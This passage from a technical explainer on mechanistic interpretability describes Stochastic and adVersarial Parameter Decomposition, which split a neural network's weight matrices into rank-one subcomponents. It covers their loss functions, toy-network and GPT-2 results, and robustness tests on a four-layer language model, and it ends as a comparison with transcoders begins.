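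Like APD's attributions, L3D relies on gradients at the original weights, so it may have almost no gradient to decompose where attention is saturated. Its directions also do not have to sum to the original weights, so comparing the two would not reveal a mechanism that L3D missed.

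## Learning which components an input needs

Bushnaq and colleagues published Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in June 2025. Like APD, it looks for sparsely used parts that sum to the original weights, but it replaces APD's network-sized components with rank-one pieces. It also tests which parts matter by removing them and checking whether the output changes, instead of using gradients to guess.

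### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of $C$ subcomponents and learns both vectors of each one:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

$C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix. Storing only two vectors per piece also greatly reduces APD's memory cost.

SPD needs no simplicity penalty because a rank-one piece of a single matrix is already simple. However, it splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers into several subcomponents that the same inputs need, and someone has to group these at the end. Bushnaq and colleagues could do this by eye in their toy networks.

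### What an input needs

SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input, which is the smallest fraction of it you can keep without changing the output. If $g = 1$, you have to keep all of it, and if $g = 0.95$, you can remove up to 5 per cent. If $g = 0$, you can remove some or all of it, and the output stays the same however much you also remove of the other subcomponents with $g = 0$.

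Take the earlier ReLU neuron that receives 2 from component A and −3 from component B. Its output is zero, and with masks on both components it is

$$\text{ReLU}(2 m_A - 3 m_B)$$

Removing A entirely leaves the output at zero, so A has an importance of 0. B has an importance of 2/3, because at least two thirds of it must remain to cancel A at full strength.

Other measures would classify these components differently. A contributes 2 to the neuron, so a measure based on activation would count it as active, although the input does not need it. The gradient is zero for both components because the neuron is off, so APD's attribution would miss B. Removing both components together also leaves the output at zero, so a test of only this combination would miss B too.

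The explanatory post *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives an example from attention, where a query subcomponent has no effect if no key matches the direction it writes.

A component's importance also depends on which other components can be removed. In the earlier attention head, two components each add 10 to a score, and either one is enough. SPD can give one an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0, which leaves the second free to vary. A component can therefore have an importance of 1 even if removing it alone would not change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a missing one.

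### Random masks and the training loss

Since SPD cannot test every combination of removals, it tests a random one at each training step. The mask on a subcomponent may take any value from $g$, its lowest permitted level, up to 1. To pick a point in that range, start at $g$ and add a random fraction $r$ of the remaining distance:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\, r, \qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1)$$

The mask is always 1 at $g = 1$ and can be anything from 0 to 1 at $g = 0$. At $g = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, it is 0.8. Since $r$ doesn't depend on $g$, we can calculate how a small change in $g$ would affect the output, which gradient descent needs to adjust $g$. If $g$ is too low, the output error rises and training raises $g$.

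Finding the true importances directly would take too much compute, so SPD trains a small MLP for each subcomponent to predict them. Its only input is the amount of the read direction in the current activation, $v_c \cdot a$. This number passes through a hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and a final function clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch and record its outputs and the activation that enters each matrix.
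2. Predict an importance for every subcomponent on every input.
3. Draw random masks, and run the network with all its matrices masked.
4. Run it again with only one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance MLPs together to lower the total loss.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_l \Big\| W^l - \sum_c u^l_c v_c^{l\top} \Big\|^2 + \beta_1 D_{\text{all}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{single}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g^l_c|^p$$

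where $N$ is the number of weights, and $D_{\text{all}}$ and $D_{\text{single}}$ are the differences from the original output in steps 3 and 4. For language models, $D$ would be the KL divergence. The first term keeps the sum faithful, and the last keeps importances low. Without the last term, the MLPs could output 1 for every subcomponent on every input, and the masks would never remove anything.

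The power $p$ affects how SPD treats redundant parts. In the attention head, an importance of 0.5 for each component also guarantees a score of at least 10. With $p = 2$, the penalty for this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for keeping one component whole. With $p$ below 1, keeping one whole has the smaller penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues used $p = 2$ for most of their toy networks, which all had quite simple mechanisms. In a network with many redundant parts, that setting could leave many subcomponents partly important.

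### The three-neuron layer

Consider again the 3×2 matrix whose rows point 120 degrees apart, followed by three ReLU neurons. SVD cannot separate its three mechanisms because it returns at most two pieces. Give each row its own subcomponent, so that subcomponent $i$ reads row $i$ and writes to neuron $i$. The input (1, 0) lies along the first row, and the three subcomponents read 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With masks, the layer outputs

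$$\text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} m_1 \\ -0.5\, m_2 \\ -0.5\, m_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} m_1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second and third masks have no effect, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The importances are therefore 1, 0 and 0, even though all three subcomponents read nonzero values. By symmetry, each of the other two features needs only its own subcomponent. The small MLPs can learn this easily, since a subcomponent matters here exactly when it reads a positive number. The input (−1, 0) needs two subcomponents, because the second and third each read 0.5.

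The earlier split into two columns needs an average of 1.67 pieces per feature, compared with 1 for the three rows, so the penalty on importance favours the rows.

The same example shows why the penalty has to be weak. Suppose $p = 1$, the output error is the squared error, and only the run with all matrices masked counts. The part of the loss that depends on $g_1$, averaged over $r$, is

$$\frac{(1 - g_1)^2}{3} + \beta_3\, g_1$$

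which is lowest at $g_1 = 1 - 1.5\beta_3$. With $\beta_3 = 0.003$, the value used for the smallest superposition network, $g_1$ settles at about 0.996. With $\beta_3 = 0.3$ it would fall to 0.55, and the masks would often weaken a subcomponent that the input needs.

### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues first applied SPD to the superposition networks from the APD experiments. They also made a harder version of each by inserting an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two steps that compress and rebuild the features. The five-feature version should decompose into five subcomponents for the features and two for the 2×2 identity matrix, which every input needs. Adding the identity matrix tests whether SPD avoids feature splitting on a linear map.

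SPD found the expected parts in all four networks. In the original five-feature network, it started with 20 subcomponents and shrank the 15 extra ones to nearly zero. The average cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000 in every case. The table compares their lengths, where 1 is correct.

| Toy network | Expected subcomponents | Length with SPD | Length with APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 | 0.993 | 0.89 |
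| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 40 | 1.010 | 0.94 |
| 5 features, with identity | 5 + 2 | 0.992 | Parts not found |
| 40 features, with identity | 40 + 10 | 1.031 | Parts not found |

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's shrinkage to its simplicity penalty, which falls when a component's weights get smaller. SPD penalises only the importances, so making a subcomponent's weights smaller doesn't reduce the penalty. The importances can still shrink a little, but this does less harm because they set only the lowest value each mask can take.

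The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons gave a less clear result. For the MLP's input matrix, SPD found one subcomponent per function, which used the same neurons as the original network. But the run started with 100 subcomponents, so it doesn't show that SPD would have found that number by itself. For the output matrix, SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all important together, in effect a single part of rank 50. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 parts.

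Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$, but they admit that they had not known in advance which answer to expect for the output matrix. Bhagat and colleagues have doubts about what this network computes, which makes it even harder to treat either answer as a known solution.

SPD also handled versions with the neurons spread over two or three layers, including a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. These runs started with 400 or 500 subcomponents, more than needed, and SPD still found one group per function across the layers. APD struggled with more than two layers. However, SPD's results on these networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents affected the neurons slightly too strongly, for unknown reasons.

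SPD seems easier to tune than APD, partly because the researcher no longer has to guess how many components each input uses. Masks are also almost never exactly zero, so even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 keeps receiving gradients, and training can correct mistakes. Goodfire still reports "non-trivial sensitivity" to the settings. In the 100-function network, many subcomponents were important for one input when the importance penalty was too weak, and SPD split the rank-50 part into about 100 pieces when it was too strong, which looked like feature splitting.

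The splitting occurred because the original SPD let masks fall slightly below zero to keep gradients flowing. A negative mask reverses the sign of a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues call the problem a "math bug" in a post about their later VPD paper. The paper reports that the splitting largely disappears when masks stay at zero or above, which supports the claim that SPD resists splitting, at least in a network this small.

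### Importance in a sequence

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The small MLPs are a poor fit for text because each takes input from only one position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for predicting what follows "manager". If both enter a matrix as the same vector, an MLP that receives only that vector has to give them the same importance.

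Christensen and Smith therefore put a small attention block, with one layer and one head, before the importance MLPs. It combines information from different positions and adds information about where each token is, so a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on the rest of the text. The block takes more compute, and training on sequences of 1,024 tokens ran at six steps per second, compared with nine or ten for the simpler versions.

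They tested it on an induction head, a well-known circuit that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. Their toy transformer had two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs and a vocabulary of 128 tokens. A special token, S, appeared once at a random position and again at the end of the sequence. The model had to predict the token that had followed the first S. In the first layer, the token after the first S attends to S and records that it follows S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the token with this record and copies it as the prediction.

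SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. It needed only one for each of the query, key and value matrices in the first layer, and one for each of the query and key matrices in the second. These subcomponents were important mostly at the positions where the circuit should use them. The second layer's value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time. It needs more than one because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens, and a single rank-one subcomponent can only write different amounts of one direction.

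Christensen and Smith also found that the first key subcomponent makes the key at each position match the position code of the next token, so that each token can attend to the one before it. When they removed the position code from the query of the token after S, its attention to S fell from 1.0 to 0.094. SPD also needed fewer pieces than a baseline that removed singular vectors one by one.

The attention patterns matched less well than the output. The KL divergence between the original and decomposed patterns was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. This may be harmless, since the loss depended only on the final prediction and attention from irrelevant positions could change without affecting it. But the mismatch means the two models do not compute the answer in exactly the same way.

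### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They hoped to find the weights behind particular facts without running a decomposition over a large dataset. They used importance MLPs that read the full activation vector at one position, so this experiment did not test the new attention block.

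With so little data, SPD can find a shortcut in which a few subcomponents in the last layer write "golf" or "basketball" directly into the residual stream and everything else has an importance of 0. Matching the weights does not prevent this, because unneeded subcomponents can make up the difference. Christensen and Smith therefore added losses that replace only a random subset of layers at each step and leave the rest of GPT-2 intact. A shortcut in one layer then has to work with the original versions of other layers.

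They found 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two were important only for Bryant's sentence, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was important only for "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original weights. If $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are a subcomponent's write and read directions, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\, \hat{u} \hat{v}^\top$$

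The edit stops the matrix from writing along $\hat{u}$ in response to $\hat{v}$. It sharply lowered the probability of the athlete's correct sport and had little effect on 100 other facts. For Kobe Bryant, editing both name tokens worked best.

These edits show that the subcomponents affect GPT-2's answers, but it is less clear that they contain the link from athlete to sport. A subcomponent that reads "Woods" might carry much else about Tiger Woods, and with two training sentences nothing would force SPD to separate that from his sport. As evidence that the edit is narrow, Christensen and Smith note that GPT-2 still completes "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". But that prompt does not contain his name, so a subcomponent that reads the name would have nothing to read. Asking the edited model for his nationality would be a better test.

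The location of the fact is uncertain too. Christensen and Smith themselves argue that an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact. GPT-2 could still predict Bryant's sport after they removed the whole MLP layer where editing that fact was most effective.

### Computation inside the importance network

The importance network reads the input and controls the masks, so it could do part of the computation itself. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with the 2×2 identity matrix. A proper decomposition has two pieces, and most inputs need both. Suppose instead there are four pieces, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each reading and writing its own direction. If the importance network picks the piece closest to the input, that piece alone gives roughly the right output. This decomposition looks sparser only because the importance network has identified the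 input's approximate direction.

The four pieces add up to twice the identity matrix. SPD could make the sum faithful by adding two unused filler pieces that subtract the extra. If the masks equalled the importances, this would give the correct output for an input such as (1, 0), which lies along one of the four directions. With random masks, however, the output becomes (2, 0) when a mask keeps the neighbouring pieces and removes the filler, and (0, 0) when it does the opposite. A piece can therefore have an importance of 0 only if including it at a random strength does not harm the output.

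Christensen and Smith partly gave up this protection. In addition to using random masks, they trained with a loss that sets each mask equal to its importance, because it is less noisy and helps training converge. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on such masks makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial, so it doesn't show that the parts match the original computation. The reconstruction errors for the induction head, about 0.0001, were measured with these masks, so they are weak evidence that the decomposition is right. The experiments on the position code and the edits to GPT-2's own weights are more convincing because they intervene on the original models.

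If random masks work as intended, a more powerful importance network does no harm, because it can only predict which parts are removable. It may even be necessary. An MLP that receives only one subcomponent's input has no information about whether a query will match a key, so it may have to mark the query as important in case it does. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use an eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations from all matrices and positions at once. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose.

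A network that large could exploit any combination of removals that the masks don't test. Random masks may almost never include a damaging combination by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, in decompositions trained only on random masks, removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded components made the output worse than random.

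## Testing components by removing the unneeded ones in any combination

Random masks seldom produce a damaging combination because, with thousands of components, most sets of random masks are similar. For example, if 1,000 masks each take a random value between 0 and 1, their average is within 0.02 of one half about 95 per cent of the time. For adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random masks and added others optimised to do as much damage as possible.

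The extra masks enforce a criterion that they call mechanistic faithfulness. On any input, every set of components that includes the needed ones must be enough to compute the network's output. Partial removals count as well, so with the same kind of mask as in SPD,

$$f(x, W'(r)) \approx f(x, W) \quad \text{for every } r$$

where $r$ contains one number $r_c$ from 0 to 1 for each component, which sets its mask between its causal importance and 1, and $W'(r)$ stands for the masked weights.

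### Components that cancel

A weaker criterion would require only that removing all unneeded components at once leave the output unchanged. Two components that cancel can pass that test even though the network uses both. Suppose a model has to choose between "her" and "his", and "her" scores higher by 1. Component A adds 3 to this lead and component B subtracts 3, so removing both leaves the lead at 1.

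| Components kept | Lead of "her" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.73 |
| A only | 4 | 0.98 |
| B only | −2 | 0.12 |

Removing components A and B together doesn't change the prediction, and neither does halving both. Under mechanistic faithfulness, both still count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the prediction. This makes the list of needed components longer, but having A on the list is useful to anyone who later edits A.

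Many methods for finding circuits use something like the weaker test. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that some methods look for the largest set of nodes they can remove without changing the output, and others remove nodes at random. They think this casts doubt on most of the circuits in the literature. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues on weight-sparse transformers, but argues that the circuits left by pruning do not match the model's true computations.

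### One component per training input

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of what the weaker test lets through. For every training input $x$, invent a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that produces the right output on that input by itself:

$$f(x, \theta_x) = f(x, \theta)$$

We can give $\theta_x$ an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on all other inputs. As in the earlier APD loophole, one last component that no input needs makes the sum correct.

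The output is always right, but you could invent these components without looking inside the network. They amount to a lookup table of the training data and would be useless on a new input.

The table does not satisfy mechanistic faithfulness. On input $x_1$, you can keep $\theta_{x_1}$ and $\theta_{x_2}$ and remove everything else under this test. The sum of these two vectors is a network that wasn't designed for any task, so its output will almost certainly be wrong.

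The stricter criterion also makes it possible to combine explanations. If the components in set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$, then the two sets together must work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1, \sum_{S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f(x_1, \theta), \qquad f\Big(x_2, \sum_{S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f(x_2, \theta)$$

Someone might work out how a model closes brackets and, separately, how it predicts pronouns. The two explanations might not both hold in a single network unless the unneeded components can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output.

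### Eight directions for a two-dimensional matrix

Feature splitting is a milder version of the lookup table. Take the 2×2 identity matrix again, which the previous section split into four pieces, and use eight this time. Their directions $u_k$ are 22.5 degrees apart and cover a half circle. Each piece projects its input onto its own direction, and together they come to four times the identity:

$$P_k = u_k u_k^\top, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{8} P_k = 4I, \qquad R = I - 4I = -3I$$

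The remainder $R$ makes the sum correct. If only the matching piece counts as needed for an input $x$ along one of the eight directions, the other seven pieces and the remainder have an importance of 0, so their masks can take any value.

| Other seven pieces | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | $x$ |
| Kept | Kept | $x$ |
| Halved | Halved | $x$ |
| Kept | Removed | $4x$ |
| Removed | Kept | $-2x$ |

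The needed piece alone gives the right answer. Random masks also give it on average, since their mean is one half, but for an input of length 1 their mean squared error is 1, so a typical error is about as large as the output. The worst masks give a squared error of 9.

Finer splits do worse. With $N$ evenly spaced pieces, the sum is $N/2$ times the identity, and the squared errors for an input of length 1 are

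$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{12} \cdot \frac{N}{2}\left(\frac{N}{2} - 1\right), \qquad \text{worst} = \left(\frac{N}{2} - 1\right)^2$$

For 16 pieces, these come to 4.7 and 49. Shrinking each of the eight pieces to a quarter of its size removes the remainder, but an input along one of their directions then needs seven of them, all except the perpendicular one. The ordinary split into two perpendicular pieces never needs more than two and has no remainder. So splitting a mechanism too finely increases either the error under some masks or the number of pieces in use. A transcoder has no equivalent test, because its inactive latents stay off and what they would add is never tested.

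The example also shows that the criteria don't always determine a unique decomposition. Any two perpendicular directions split the identity matrix equally well, and most inputs need both pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have trouble separating the circuits in a layer if many of them were in use at every token.

### Remainder components

SPD only encouraged its subcomponents to sum to the original weights. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder, called a delta component, to each matrix:

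$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c u^l_c v_c^{l\top}$$

A delta component can have any rank, so it could hide much of the network's computation. VPD discourages this by fixing the importance of every delta component at 0, so that training tests whether the output is preserved when the component is removed, and by adding a loss on the squared size of the component's entries.

### Masks that do the most damage

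VPD finds its adversarial masks by gradient ascent on the values $r_c$. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Start with the values of $r_c$ left over from the previous step.
2. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.
3. Compute how the divergence would change with each $r_c$, and move every value in the direction that increases it. Set any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
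4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Run the masked model once more, adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the divergence, and update the values of $r_c$ a third time to increase it.

In the example with eight directions, if the starting masks make the output slightly too long, gradient ascent raises the masks on the seven unneeded pieces and lowers the mask on the remainder until the output reaches $4x$. If the output starts slightly too short, the masks move the other way until the output reaches $-2x$. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes this search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance.

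A batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens each. With 38,912 subcomponents, that makes about 1.3 billion values of $r_c$. Searching from scratch for every batch would take too much compute, so VPD carries the values over from one batch to the next. The values for each position are then applied to a new text at every step, which makes it hard for them to fit any one text.

With this shortcut, the search could get stuck at masks that do little damage, which would make the adversarial loss look better than it should. So for evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start with fresh mask values and take more steps, sharing each subcomponent's value across the texts in a batch.

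VPD also changes which matrices it masks. SPD does a separate run for each matrix, which would mean 24 extra runs for a model with 24 matrices. VPD instead picks a random number from 1 to 24 at each token position and masks that many matrices there, so the number of masked matrices can vary from one to all 24 within a single run.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second, otherwise identical decomposition without the adversarial loss. The decomposition trained with the adversarial loss had lower cross-entropy loss, especially at small values of $r$, where the masks remove most of each unneeded subcomponent. Random masks rarely remove that much, so one would expect training with them to fail there.

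### Why rank one is not simple enough

Suppose one piece of a matrix reads $v_1$ and writes $u$, and another reads $v_2$ and also writes $u$. Their sum has rank one too:

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top$$

A decomposition should keep two pieces apart if they belong to unrelated mechanisms that no token uses together. But the importance loss doesn't favor keeping them apart, because the merged piece is needed exactly as often as the two separate pieces combined. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, and the sum of each group has rank one. With the importance loss alone, VPD could return eight pieces instead of the correct 64.

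In practice, some subcomponents did seem to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed strongly along the read direction and the other when the input pointed strongly the opposite way. The two poles of a gated neuron can also do unrelated jobs.

VPD's answer is a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is needed. For a batch with $T$ tokens in total,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{c,t}^{\,p}$$

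where $s_c$ is roughly the number of tokens that need subcomponent $c$. If a merged piece is needed on 1,000 tokens, it adds 1,000 × 9.97, or about 9,970, to the sum. Two separate pieces needed on 500 tokens each add 2 × 500 × 8.97, or about 8,970. The split saves about 10 per cent, while the importance loss is the same either way. If both pieces were needed on all 1,000 tokens, splitting would double the penalty.

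Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also offer a reason for the logarithm. To describe a subcomponent, you have to round its numbers to some precision, and the rounding error does a little harm each time the network uses the subcomponent. Subcomponents that are used more often therefore need more precise numbers. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one extra bit per number.

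The frequency penalty favours splitting a subcomponent whenever the two pieces would be needed on different tokens, whether or not the network has two mechanisms there. The reconstruction losses have to prevent excessive splitting. If the penalty is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents, each with several roles. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their penalty is the best one, and there is no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

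### The five losses

The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

| Loss | What it measures | Criterion | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | KL divergence under the most damaging masks found | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
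| Stochastic | KL divergence under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of $g^p$ over subcomponents, averaged over tokens | Minimality | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | How often each subcomponent is needed, with extra weight on frequent use | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
| Delta | Mean squared entry of the remainders | Parameter faithfulness | 10,000,000 |

The random masks are still useful because they keep training from stalling early on and from focusing on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

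The last coefficient is so large because it multiplies a tiny number. By the end of training, the mean squared entry of the remainders was 0.0000024, so the subcomponents were off by about 0.0015 on a typical weight. Even so, this term made up about 24 of the final total loss of 24.62.

The power $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. The high power at the start makes training easier, but an importance of 0.1 then adds only 0.01 to the sum. By the end it adds about 0.4, so the penalty for leaving many subcomponents slightly important is much larger, and the sum is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

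Applying VPD to a new model still takes tuning. The importance coefficient and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversarial search usually need the most adjustment. If the importance coefficient is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are in use at once. The number of subcomponents matters less, as long as there are more than enough.

### Grouping subcomponents

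In SPD's toy networks, researchers could group the subcomponents by eye. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues group them with an algorithm based on the same minimum-description-length trade-off as in APD, where $\alpha$ is again the number of bits needed to describe each rank-one piece. A group counts as needed at a token if any of its members has an importance above 0.01.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It picks each merge at random, strongly favouring those that give the shortest descriptions, because it might get stuck if it always took the best one. The best merge has an 18 per cent chance of being picked, and the best five together have a 63 per cent chance. The algorithm continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merges stopped shortening the description.

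With 10,000 groups, merging two subcomponents that are needed equally often is worthwhile when $\alpha$ is below about 6.6, if each is needed on half of the tokens that need the other. If the overlap is 90 per cent, the limit rises to about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they seldom used the groups in their analyses because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

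The grouping also misses mechanisms that span several token positions, because it counts only subcomponents needed at the same token. For example, an attention circuit may use a query subcomponent at one token and a key subcomponent at an earlier one, and the two might never be needed at the same position.

VPD groups subcomponents into mechanisms only after training, which makes its adversarial test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, the output doesn't need to stay the same when only one of them is removed. But VPD has no groups during training, so it tests every combination of the two.

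### Decomposing a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-layer, 67-million-weight model described earlier, which they had trained on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding matrix, using about 13 billion tokens of the same data.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth.

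| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above 0 at each token position, about 2 per cent of those alive. That is between eight and nine per matrix, compared with up to 768 in a full set of singular vectors. The vectors of 205 subcomponents contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the weights in the 24 matrices. Even so, 205 interacting parts are a lot for a person to follow on a single token.

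### How well the needed parts predict text

A short list of components is only useful if those components can perform the model's computation without the others. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's cross-entropy loss under several kinds of mask, always leaving out the delta components. They also report the pretraining compute recovered, which is how far through training the original model was when it first reached the same loss.

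| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importance above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importance above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss falls very slowly near the end of training, so even a small rise in loss greatly lowers the compute recovered. Leaving out only the delta components raises the loss by 0.01 and lowers compute recovered by nearly a fifth. The row for importance above 0 is the most relevant, because it keeps exactly the parts that VPD marks as needed. In that row, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 19. The original model had reached the same loss after only 12 per cent of its training, so the parts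 marked as unneeded must include much of what it learned later.

VPD does not train on masks that keep only the needed subcomponents, so these rows are a fair test. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 makes almost no difference, so subcomponents with very low importance contribute little.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with an earlier GPT-4 result, in which a sparse autoencoder in a single layer recovered about 10 per cent. VPD replaced all the attention and MLP matrices and recovered 8 to 27 per cent under masks. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 is vastly larger. It also assumes, as they note, that both models used their training compute about equally well.

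### Robustness to longer searches

The adversarial test gives worse results the longer the search for damaging masks continues. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on a batch of 128 texts:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

By comparison, random masks gave a divergence of 0.24 in the final evaluation. At 20 steps, the masked model's text is not entirely nonsensical. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps and above, the masked model is therefore far worse than this uniform model, although the masks remove only parts that VPD classifies as unneeded. Goodfire claims in its summary that subcomponents which meet all its criteria are real computational structure. By this measure, the decomposition only partly meets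 the removal criterion.

Some of this failure may be unavoidable. When a network has more circuits than neurons, the circuits that an input does not use still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each shift a token's score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the circuits are present, and random masks typically leave a total shift of about 0.09, which hardly matters. But an unrestricted search can keep the 500 that raise the score and remove the 500 that lower it, for a shift of 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150. To be robust to every combination of removals, you would have to list all 1,000 circuits as needed, although the input does not use any of them in an ordinary sense.

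This is why the evaluation shares masks across a batch. The noise from an unused circuit may push a score up in one text and down in another, so masks fitted to one text should do little harm on others. A real flaw in the decomposition would do damage on many texts at once. The masks that produced the KL divergence of 40 were shared across 128 texts, so noise seems unlikely to explain all of it, though the search still had tens of thousands of values to adjust. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much more robustness is possible and that their search method is fairly primitive.

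They don't know for certain how robust the decomposition must be, and suggest deciding based on the removals people will actually make. For example, an editor might remove the subcomponents needed for biology and want the model to behave as before on everything else. That combination is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would probably be limited to that text. For this purpose, the decomposition may not have to withstand hundreds of steps of deliberate search.

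A safety researcher might want something stronger, such as evidence that the parts left off a list cannot affect a particular decision. The results at 160 steps matter much more for that purpose, because they show that removing the wrong combination of parts marked as unneeded can completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think such parts are slightly involved in the computation, and that leaving them out makes a description much shorter but still accurate for nearly every case of interest.

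## Weight components and transcoder latents compared on one model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same four-layer model that they decomposed with VPD, so the results can be compared.

The comparison has limits. The model has only 67 million weights, and the people who ran the tests had developed one of the methods. VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million, so longer training might have helped the transcoders.

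The main tests don't include plain sparse autoencoders, but transcoders are probably harder to beat. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on an artificial MLP that has known features and allows only eight active neurons per token. Both dictionaries had 8,192 latents, exactly enough to represent the true features. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration. The autoencoder's average similarity to the true output directions was 0.37 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder benefits from having nearly the same form as this MLP, but it stayed ahead even when its sparsity rule differed from the MLP's.

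### Three ways to count active units

Of two equally accurate decompositions, the one with fewer active parts gives the shorter explanation if the parts are about equally complicated, but here they are not. A per-layer transcoder latent reads with one vector of 768 numbers and writes with another, so it has 1,536 weights. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 weights, and every MLP has two matrices. A cross-layer latent in the first layer has one vector to read with and four to write with, so it also has 3,840 weights.

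Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count active units per module, active units per MLP reconstruction, and active parameters. A module is one layer's set of latents in a transcoder and a single weight matrix in VPD. The table gives all three counts for a case where every method has 16 active units per module. The cross-layer figures are averages over the four layers.

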